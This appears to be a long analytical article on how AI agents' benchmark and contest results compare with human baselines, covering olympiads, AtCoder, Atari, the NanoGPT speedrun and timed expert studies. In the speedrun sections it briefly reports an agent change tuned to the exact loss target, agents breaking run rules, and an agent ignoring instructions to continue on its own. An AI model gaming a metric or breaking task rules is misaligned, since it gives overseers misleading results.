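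By August 2026, agents were winning medals in most of the competitions. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 80.0% of them for its own system, which ran on a DeepSeek model, and in 73.3% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The gap is five competitions, and each system had only one full run. The variation between o1-preview's runs in 2024 implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points per run. If the new systems vary as much, two equally good ones would differ by at least this gap more than a quarter of the time. The difference in gold medals, 49 against 34, is harder to attribute to chance.

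The two systems' scores come from different selection procedures. For Praxist, Li and colleagues report the highest-scoring official attempt on each task that passed an integrity check. They rejected 90,423 other attempts because these came from contaminated lines of work. Human competitors on Kaggle must choose their final submissions before seeing their scores on the hidden test data. If Li and colleagues used hidden-test scores to choose among Praxist's attempts, as their description suggests, some of its medals may come from picking a lucky attempt.

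### How much work counts as one entry

In the original MLE-bench study, extra attempts helped much more than extra time. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions when given 24 hours for each, and in 11.8% when given 100 hours. For o1-preview, counting the best of eight attempts doubled the medal rate from 16.9% to 34.1%. If o1-preview had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have raised the rate to 77%, so most of its failures were in competitions where it could hardly ever win a medal.

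Compute budgets have grown too. The 2024 agents had one mid-range graphics processor for 24 hours. Li and colleagues allowed up to eight experiments at once, each on a much more powerful processor, usually for the same 24 hours, which gives up to 192 processor-hours per competition instead of 24. Comparing only the time limits would miss this increase.

The comparison changes again when measured in money. Praxist spent about $3,054 on model use for all 75 competitions, or $41 per competition, while Claude Code used the equivalent of $38,370, or $512 per competition. These figures exclude processor costs. A Kaggle team working evenings for two months would cost far more at professional wages, although most competitors aren't paid for their time.

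The mathematician Terence Tao made the general argument in July 2025, just after the olympiad. He asked readers to imagine changing the contest for a team of six students. Their leader might give them days for each problem, rewrite the problems in an easier form, let them use textbooks and the internet, or let them work together. The leader might also suggest promising approaches, submit only the best of the six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough.

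The students would still have written every answer, but Tao argued that a team that might not always reach bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these altered rules. He concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with contestants, or with each other, unless someone other than the competing companies sets the test conditions. He also declined to comment on self-reported results whose method wasn't disclosed before the contest.

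Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems changed with the procedure used. According to Marcus, the model averaged 13 points in an independent test, too few for bronze. Two researchers then got the same model to solve five of the six problems by leading it through several steps. They gave it specific hints on two of those five, but the other three alone would be worth 21 points.

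Selecting the best answer may help less than Tao's example suggests. The British Mathematical Olympiad lists each UK student's marks on every problem in 2026. Three of the students won bronze with 22 points each. Taking the best of their three answers to each problem gives 23 points, just enough for silver. The gain is small because they solved the same problems and failed on the same ones. Adding their silver-medal teammate raises the total to 26, still three short of gold. These totals don't measure what the students could have done by working together or with more time.

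### What official supervision covers

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing AI systems with each other. It argues that almost all high-school students would still score zero under most of the changes Tao describes, so a model that scores 35 is impressive either way. This is a good reply if the claim is that AI has surpassed ordinary students, but Tao's example was about students already close to a medal, and the conditions could easily decide which medal they win.

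According to the post, it is also fair for an AI to run many lines of thought at once, since it can do so in real work. That seems right for judging whether the system is useful. But an employer could also hire several people, so comparing their value would require knowing what each option costs, and neither company disclosed how much computing its olympiad entry used.

Another reply is that companies can enter officially and follow the contest's rules, which would exclude most of Tao's changes. The table shows how far four entries from 2025 did so.

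| | Google, IMO | OpenAI, IMO | Google, ICPC | OpenAI, ICPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Same as students | Same as students | Same, but started 10 minutes late | Same as students |
| Tools | None | None | Could run code | Could run code, no internet |
| Parallel work | Several solutions at once | Not disclosed | Several agents per problem | Two models |
| Who checked the answers | IMO graders | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI | ICPC | ICPC judge |

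This was a clear improvement on 2024, when people translated the problems into formal language for Google's system, which took up to three days on some of them, according to Willison. In 2025 Google still gave its model a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems, but this seems a minor difference because students prepare with similar material.

Contest organisers checked the AI systems' answers much better than the process that produced them. Marcus writes that the IMO supervised Google's run, but *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, by the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American, quotes the IMO's president as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the computing used and any human involvement. A grader writes in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that there were no formal rules for AI entries, and that company representatives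 walked around the closing party with laptops asking graders to mark solutions. ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not confirm how the system had produced them.

The 2026 olympiad had stricter conditions. According to GMA News, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their answers to the organisers for grading within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention. These conditions address most of Tao's list, provided that someone checked compliance. They don't limit parallel work, and a company that did badly could still withhold its result unless the organisers published every entrant's.

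The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence published detailed rules in advance for its 2026 AI track (IOAI, 2026). On each of two days, entrants get six hours to solve three problems, starting at the same time as the students. They can make up to 50 submissions per problem, all scored on the same system. Companies still run their own models, so the amount of computing used to find a solution can differ.

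### One final in Tokyo

The AtCoder World Tour Finals invite 12 of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo for each division. In the heuristic division, they compete to find the best solution to one open-ended problem. In 2025 an OpenAI model entered and worked for ten hours without human help. It led for much of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won. The model came second, ahead of 11 finalists.

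The result showed that at least one person could beat that model on that problem in ten hours, but it is weak evidence that the best people were better in general. If all 13 entrants had been equally good, a human would have won 12 times out of 13. Even a model with an even chance of beating whichever of the 12 humans did best on the day would lose half of such finals. Second place is more informative, since an entrant no better than the average finalist would finish in the top two only 15% of the time.

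Second out of 13 is the top 15%, which understates this result. Two months earlier, a different AI agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in an open AtCoder contest, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. That is about the top 2%, but the field was much weaker.

By contrast, OpenAI won both divisions of the 2026 finals, first the heuristic and then the algorithm division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it won the heuristic division by a wide margin, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour humans. For the algorithm division, where contestants look for exact solutions, The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives the score as 8,300 points to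 4,300 for the best human. The system solved all five problems, including two that no finalist solved.

If the two results were independent, an entrant no better than the average finalist would win both divisions less than 1% of the time. Together with the margins, this is strong evidence that the system was better than these finalists under contest conditions. But OpenAI entered a model plus software that let it use more computing during the contest, and hasn't said how much computing the system used. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) also barred submissions from 22:00 to 08:00 between the two days. That pause lets people sleep, but an agent that kept working through it would gain up to ten hours.

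The ranking alone doesn't show how much human work the winning margin represents. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the heuristic score, and stressed that this was hard to predict. An organiser could find out by leaving the problem open to the finalists after the contest and recording how long they took to catch up.

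## Speedrun records and the human effort behind them

### Atari: a tester or a champion

AI researchers had to choose between ordinary and record-breaking human baselines well before anyone raced to train language models. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen image, and compared its scores with those of one professional games tester. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this baseline represents a person with two hours of play. Other researchers adopted the tester's scores and put their own results on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

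normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

In the game Asterix, random play earns 210 points and the human tester averaged about 8,500. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained an agent that scored about 28,000, so its margin over random play was 335% of the tester's. Results like this led to many claims of superhuman play.

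Toromanoff and colleagues then replaced the tester's score with the world record as the human baseline, using the records they found for 58 of 61 games. The median world record was 4,400% on a scale where the tester's score is 100%. Rainbow, the leading agent they examined, had a median score of 200% against the tester but only 4.2% against the records, and it beat the record in two games.

Researchers disagree on how to describe the tester. Toromanoff and colleagues call the baseline a beginner's, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) calls the same scores professional and still uses them as its reference. Both labels fit, because this person tested games for a living but had barely played these ones.

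World records are also a harsh standard in other ways. A record is the best single game anyone has played, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged their agents' scores over 100 games, so luck raises the human scores more. Earlier studies had stopped agents after 30 minutes of play, while the human records took several hours. Removing that limit let an improved version of Rainbow beat four records instead of one, but its median score rose only from 2.8% to 3.1%. The time limit therefore explains little of the gap in a typical game.

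Later agents did much better. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) beat the world record in 24 of 57 games after training on a billion frames, or about 4,600 hours of play at 60 frames a second. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that no agent had yet averaged 80% of the world records. The best average was 77%, on a version of the measure that caps very high scores. So eight years after DQN, the best agents scored far above the tester in most games but still below the champion in more than half.

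### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The clock stops when the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 27.

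In its April 2026 note, METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Some official times are calculated rather than measured directly. Because machines differ slightly, a contributor runs both the old record and the new code on the same hardware, and the organisers subtract the difference from the old official time. METR gives the example of an 86.10-second record that a contributor could only reproduce in 86.74 seconds. The new code took 86.22 seconds, 0.52 seconds less, so the official record became 85.58 seconds. Changes in measurement can also shift a record by as much as a real improvement does. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) shows that re-timing the 21st record raised it from 176 to 179.8 seconds, a bigger change than most of the next 20 records made.

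A METR researcher used Claude Code to sort the records by "depth", the note's term for how hard each idea would have been to think of.

| Depth | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | Muon, a method for updating the model's parameters during training |
| Deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of one from another area | Adding information about pairs of neighbouring tokens to each layer |
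| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | A library upgrade or a change of settings | Installing a newer version of PyTorch |

Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Since speedups multiply, that leaves about 1.5-fold for everything deeper.

The researcher also sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. On a log scale, imports account for about 55% of the progress and inventions for about 14%. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon), compared with a third of the later ones.

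These labels are one researcher's judgement, made with a model's help, so the shares are approximate. But the imported share is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall conclusion much.

### Whose work is in a record

Each contributor starts from the fastest existing code, so the 1.43-minute record builds on the work of everyone before them. By April 2026 there were 82 records and 38 contributors, and METR found that ten people accounted for 90% of the speedup.

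A speedrun record can also depend on work by people who never entered. The 12th record cut training time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. The contributor mostly moved the code over to it, while the people who built the tool had done the difficult engineering. An AI agent that makes the same switch has matched only the contributor's share of the work.

Contributors spent most of their time on failed attempts, which the record history leaves out. One person told METR that a record that improved on the last by 0.7% took about 25 hours, 20 of them spent exploring ideas that mostly failed. Another record came from about three days of trying some 30 ideas, one of which worked.

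### Records credited to AI

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) gives the gains for three of them: 0.9% for Locus, 1.3% for Hiverge and 1.6% for Aster itself, which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. The fourth agent, Station, found that compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

These gains are about average for their period. Between the 19th and 82nd records, training time fell by 57%, or about 1.3% per record. METR rates all four AI contributions as shallow or moderate, but says that a random handful of recent human records would look similar.

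For these four records, the developers also didn't disclose how much computing their agents used, how many runs failed, or how closely people directed them. *Aster* reports that its agent needed only eight iterations, but that doesn't include the work of building the agent.

### Estimating the hours

In July 2026 METR tried to work out how much effort the human progress had taken. It interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and asked about six records in detail. The contributors estimated that these took 142 hours in total, for improvements adding up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%.

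To cover the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 read each code change and the discussion around it, then estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% gain. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by that factor. This gives about 1,650 hours for the whole speedrun, or about $250,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

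Since the 19th record, the corrected figure is about 16 hours per 1% gain, which METR rounds to $2,500. Before that, a 1% gain cost about $200. The early gains came mostly from imported research, and METR's total leaves out the hours that other people spent producing it, so contributors probably didn't become 12 times less productive.

The correction factor is based on only six records, and METR's 95% interval for it runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone means the total could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 2,700 hours, and the cost of a 1% gain anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900.

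The model's estimates for individual records are unreliable. One contributor spent 40 hours on a record, mainly reading and experimenting, but the model's estimate was about seven hours because the final change was small. METR finds no trend over time in the model's estimates and treats this as tentative support for steady returns to human effort. But errors this large could easily hide a real trend. The two contributors said that records had not become quicker to find with experience, which is separate evidence, though from only two people.

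Background thinking is a bigger omission. One contributor estimated spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, on top of the time spent on particular records. Spread over that person's 18 records, this comes to 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews. Adding the 500 hours would raise METR's total by 30%, before counting anyone else's thinking, so the true cost of a 1% gain is probably above $2,500.

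Both interviewees are also unusually good at speedrunning. One spent 70 hours on their first record and 10 minutes on their latest, so a newcomer could need a very different amount of time.

### A record that broke the pattern

For its cost curve, METR assumes that each further 1% cut in training time takes about the same effort. The assumption fitted the period METR studied, when no record since the 19th had cut training time by more than 8%, but METR doubted that it would hold over a wider range.

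In October 2026 Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints retrieved from short sequences of tokens. That equals about 178 successive cuts of 1%. At 16 hours per cut, this improvement would have taken more than 2,800 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work and more than METR estimates for the first 82 records combined. It seems unlikely that one improvement took that long.

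Steady returns may still be a reasonable assumption for small refinements to an existing approach. But using METR's rate to estimate the effort behind Brunborg's record would probably give a figure that is much too high. An agent that found a similar shortcut would then appear to have done years of human work.

### The expenditure horizon

METR wanted the cost curve so that it could compare people and agents on equal budgets. Let g(x) be the percentage speedup an agent achieves after spending x dollars, and let c be what people spend per 1%. People with the same budget achieve x/c, so the expenditure horizon H is where the two are equal:

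g(H) = H/c

If an agent achieves 1.32% for $3,300 and people pay $2,500 per 1%, then H is $3,300, because people would also achieve 1.32% for that money.

A company would do better to switch from the agent to people before this break-even point, once another dollar spent on the agent buys less than a dollar spent on people. METR calls the money saved this way the cost saving, and notes that it can be much smaller than the horizon.

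A company whose agent beats people at small budgets may not be able to keep that lead at larger ones by running the agent again and again. METR compares optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, but most of them are gone by the second run. If agents no longer run out of easy gains before people do, the agent and human curves may never cross, and there would then be no horizon to measure.

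### What six agents achieved

METR started six models from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 H100 processors and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including computing costs. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would have been much cheaper.

Training times vary between runs, so METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times to avoid selecting solutions that were fast by chance. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 still had a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had one of about 1%. The four models with real gains had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

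The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the two best agents' changes and judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth merging. That leaves speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer described much of the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. One rejected change froze part of the model once the loss came within 0.001 of the target, which works for this exact target but probably for little else.

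The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. METR recalculated them for three different costs. Multiplying out the formula gives the speedup at each break-even point.

| Human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
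| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

When the assumed cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon rises 120-fold. At $1,000 per 1%, people catch up almost immediately, before the agent has found its main improvements. At $2,500, the agent has time to find them. At $10,000, the break-even point is beyond the $10,000 that METR spent on a run, so the figure of $14,400 is based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would make no further progress after reaching 1.44%.

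METR argues that the speedup at the break-even point should be fairly stable even if the assumed cost is wrong, which is true between $2,500 and $10,000. But Opus 4.8's speedup falls elevenfold when the assumed cost drops from $2,500 to $1,000. METR also says that the models' order stays roughly the same, yet GPT-5.5 is ahead at $1,000 and behind at $2,500 and $10,000. Each model had only one long run, so even the order at $2,500 could be due to chance.

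A more stable comparison is that $10,000 spent on Opus 4.8 produced an improvement of about 1.5%, which people would have achieved for $3,750 at METR's central estimate. The mergeable part alone would have cost them about $2,250. On these figures, the agent was still a poor substitute for the contributors over a full run. However, the 78th record already included some AI-generated improvements, so agents may have had less left to find than in code that only people had worked on.

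### Reproducing past records

Another use of the history is to ask whether an agent can repeat what people did. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from the first 21 records. In each task, the agent gets the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup it recovers:

score = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

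If people went from 200 seconds to 190 and the agent reaches 196, it scores 40%.

Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. Zhao and colleagues then gave them descriptions of the improvement, ranging from pseudocode to a short paper. The best result was an average of 46%, by OpenAI's o3-mini with all the hints.

When o3-mini had to build on its own work, it recovered about 60% of the speedup on the first step, 20% on the second and nothing on the third. When it started the second step from the human code instead, it recovered about 60%. Errors or awkward choices in one step evidently made the next much harder.

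These models are from early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The method has also become harder to use, because newer models may have memorized the answers. When METR started agents from the 12th record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. METR left those runs out of its main results.

A high score on this benchmark would show that an agent can turn a described idea into working code, which is a large part of research engineering, but not that it could have thought of the idea. The agent also doesn't have to decide what to try, which took contributors most of their time.

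Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a related test by the company Intology in which agents get no hints. The agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-processor machine with no internet access, and they recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

### Beating the current record

An agent can't have memorised an improvement that nobody has made yet, so asking it to beat the latest record avoids the most direct kind of contamination. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, had o3 generate about 900 versions of the leading code from August 2025. The best took 172.7 seconds, against 175.2 for the record, a gain of 1.4%, which is similar to the gain from a typical human record. But it is the best of many noisy results, and METR found with GPT-5 that such gains can vanish when someone repeats the measurement.

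Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger attempt on a different track. Contributors to that track compete to reach the same loss in the fewest training steps and can change only the optimiser (the method for updating the model's parameters) and related settings. Over two weeks, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 processor-hours. Claude reached the loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

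The 2% improvement was real, but people contributed to it. The agents could read human contributors' public proposals, and the agents' best versions relied heavily on those proposals. One of the most important ideas, Contra-Muon, came from a public proposal that Claude found only after the researchers restarted it. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to correct rule-breaking or get an agent unstuck. Claude also kept stopping to ask for instructions, despite being told to continue on its own.

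In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This is fairly direct evidence that the agents' strength was combining and tuning other people's ideas. Human contributors also do plenty of this, since a large share of the ideas on the main track were imported or adapted.

The result supports the claim that agents with a lot of computing power can advance a public research project while people keep supplying ideas. It doesn't show how far the agents would get without those ideas. It also doesn't show that the agents were cheaper than people, because nobody has estimated the human effort on this track.

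### Many runs from one starting point

In August 2026 Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the same track without internet access, so they could not look up the public ideas. There were 153 runs in total, each on eight H200 processors. The agents started at 3,290 steps and had no information about better methods except that one existed. By then the best human claim was 2,600 steps, in a proposal still awaiting acceptance.

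The table shows some of the results as a share of the 690-step gap between the starting point and the human claim.

| Model | Best result after 24 hours | Best result overall | Share of gap closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
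| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May. The 284-step difference suggests how much the public ideas helped, although in May the model also had far more time and could build on earlier sessions.

Repeated runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point, so its lead could easily be chance. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is much larger, but its run was three times as long. The gap between the top models and GPT-5.5 is too big to be chance.

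For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the most promising one. If results follow a bell curve with a typical difference of 54 steps between runs, the best of three will be about 40 steps better than an average run. The table therefore shows better-than-average performance, as does the human record.

On the main track, the early gains took far less effort than the later ones. The same may be true here, so closing 82% of the gap may take much less than 82% of the human work. The conditions were also very different, since the human contributors shared ideas and read each other's code while each agent worked alone. A better comparison would give a few researchers the same conditions as the agents, with the same starting point, computing power and time and no internet access, and measure how much of the gap they closed.

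Prime Intellect found that most of the models came up with similar ideas, and that the best ones tested them more carefully. They repeated experiments with borderline results and retried ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that did nothing before might help after other parts of the method had changed. This is good evidence that some models can now run a long series of experiments competently without supervision.

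None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the models or the task was the limit. If "new" means a breakthrough on the scale of Muon, this isn't very surprising, because METR's history has only one clear example in its first 77 records and the agent runs covered only a few months. But contributors invented the methods behind about a third of the later records. If none of the agents' ideas would meet that lower standard either, people are still contributing something to the speedrun that the agents aren't.

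## Experts recruited and timed, and the effect of familiarity

The main alternative to reusing a record is to pay people to do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The evaluator then knows how many people tried, when each started and how failed attempts ended, information that leaderboards rarely show.

METR bases its time horizons on recruited people. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, which take seconds, and contractors did the longer ones. The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens. METR paid them bonuses for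 succeeding and for beating other people's times.

Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times because human times are roughly lognormal and the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary mean does. For 21 of the tasks, they had no usable successful time, so they estimated one themselves.

These times don't have the bias of first-solve times, because they average over everyone who succeeded. But they include time that has little to do with the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

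### What the success filter leaves out

On the longer tasks, 286 attempts succeeded. The paper gives totals between 454 and 558 for the number of attempts, so the success rate was between 51% and 63%. The 168 or more failures do not affect the human times.

Kwa and colleagues had two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. Measuring how the chance of success on each task rises with time would have taken far more attempts than they could collect. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, such as lacking the right specialism, being interrupted or getting bored. The pay scheme probably added to these failures, since a contractor stuck on a hard task could earn more by giving up and starting another.

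The filter affects long tasks most, because METR paid people for at most eight hours per task. Suppose solving times are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, and everyone who hasn't finished after eight hours stops.

| True median time | People who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 92% | 1.7 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 3.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 24% | 4.4 hours |

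The longest task really takes eight times as long as the shortest, but the recorded times differ by a factor of only 2.6. An AI system that progressed from the first task to the last would appear to have made 1.4 doublings instead of three. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say it may lead them to underestimate the pace of AI progress.

They also tried counting the failures, by calculating a time horizon for the human contractors in the same way as for an AI model. The result was about 1.5 hours, because the contractors failed more than half the time on tasks longer than that. A horizon of about eight hours might be expected, since they were paid for up to eight hours.

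This greatly changes the comparison with AI. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, which is an eighth of the horizon expected of the contractors but two thirds of the 1.5 hours they achieved. Kwa and colleagues think the contractors' figure is artificially low because of the pay scheme, which seems right. But some of the failures must have been real, and an employer would have to pay for those too. Almost all of the 2,529 hours were spent on the longer tasks, so METR recorded nearly nine hours of work for each success.

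Selection also affected which tasks stayed in the study. Kwa and colleagues started with 71 short tasks and dropped the five that more than one person had failed. That may have removed some badly written questions, but it also removed questions that people found hard.

### Fixing the time and measuring the score

*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, avoided the success filter by giving every expert eight hours and measuring how good their solution was. The benchmark has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a piece of processor code run faster. Of the 71 attempts by 61 experts, 82% scored above zero, and the 13 or so that scored zero still count. Experts matched or beat the researchers' own strong solution in 24% of attempts.

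With two hours per task, the best AI agents tested in 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The 32-hour figure is the best result from four people who each worked separately for eight hours, so part of the human improvement comes from picking the best of four. Wijk and colleagues also scored the agents by their best attempts, which makes the comparison fair, but the figure represents hiring four experts and keeping only the best solution. One expert working for 32 hours might do better by building on earlier work, or worse by getting stuck on a bad idea.

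Best-of-k scoring also favors agents with erratic results. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On the processor-code task, two models each found a faster solution than any of the nine experts who tried it did.

Kwa and colleagues later included these tasks in their time-horizon calculation. They treated each task as eight hours long and counted an AI attempt as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The experts were allowed to use AI tools, so that average may be higher than it would have been without them.

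### Ten professionals on a live network

Recruited experts can also work on a real system instead of a constructed task. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and seriousness.

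The best agent used ARTEMIS, software the researchers had built to coordinate several AI models. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its score of 95 was 61% above the median professional's 59 and 15% below the winner's 111. A second version of ARTEMIS that ran only on GPT-5 scored 53, below the median professional.

The winner had scouted the network before the timed work began. Without that head start, the best agent might have come first. But the agent would have come third if the researchers had ranked participants by their number of valid findings, since it had nine and two of the professionals had 13 each. Two of the agent's 11 reports were invalid, as were five of the 11 from the GPT-5 version. The scoring did not penalize invalid reports, but a client would have to pay someone to check them.

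Ten people are too few to place the agent precisely. If one of ten professionals beats it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar professionals who would do so runs from below 1% to about 45%. Lin and colleagues say that the sample was too small for statistical tests.

The conditions may have lowered the professionals' results. Each received a flat $2,000, whether they found three weaknesses or 13, so they had less reason to keep going than METR's contractors did. They were asked to work for at least ten hours, and the comparison counts at most the first ten, whereas a normal test of this kind lasts one or two weeks. The ARTEMIS agent was also scored on its first ten hours, but it could run up to eight AI workers at once and averaged nearly three. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, which made the work easier for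 humans and AI alike.

### Estimates in place of timings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Lyptus Research both rely partly on experts' estimates of how long tasks take, to avoid timing people on every task. These estimates matter most for long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports only a few human timings for the institute's six longest tasks, which range from eight to 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with a limit on how much text they could process. The time horizons of these two models therefore depend heavily on the tasks with the least human data.

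If experts had overestimated the time those six tasks take by a factor of two, the newest models' horizons could be up to twice their correct length. Older models' horizons would barely change, because they depend on shorter tasks, so progress would look faster than it was. AISI reports that both models were well above its earlier trend, in which horizons doubled every 4.7 months. Errors in the estimates could explain some of that gap, but they can't explain why the models now solve nearly all of the longest tasks.

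An evaluator could check the estimates with little extra work by asking experts to estimate how long tasks take when other people have already been timed on them, without showing the experts those times. If the estimates were consistently too high or too low, the evaluator could correct for that in the remaining tasks.

### Contractors and maintainers

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve real issues in one of METR's own code repositories, but Kwa and colleagues give both times for only four of the issues.

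| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes | Ready to merge |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes | Needed changes first |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes | Ready to merge, on a slightly different version |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes | Could be merged, with minor flaws |

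The reported range is correct apart from rounding, but it comes from very little data. The lowest ratio is also for a solution that wasn't good enough to merge, so the real gap on that issue was probably larger.

The ratios vary more than threefold, but the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. This suggests that unfamiliarity mostly adds a fixed amount of time, here about 80 minutes to learn the code and its tools, rather than multiplying the time a task takes. The difference matters for longer tasks, such as another of the issues, which took a maintainer 235 minutes and has no contractor time. Adding 80 minutes gives an estimate of a little over five hours for a contractor, while multiplying by 12, a typical ratio in the table, gives 47 hours.

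The truth is probably in between, because a larger change usually requires understanding more of the code. Four issues, three of which took a maintainer five minutes, aren't enough to settle the question. But it would be a mistake to apply the 5-to-18 range to tasks that take days.

If unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time to each task, it would also distort the trend in AI progress, because it lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, provides some evidence of this. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were too low for their contractors, especially on the easiest issues. With those estimates, the horizon for recent models doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's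 own tasks. They think the difference in familiarity may explain the faster trend, though the tasks differ too.

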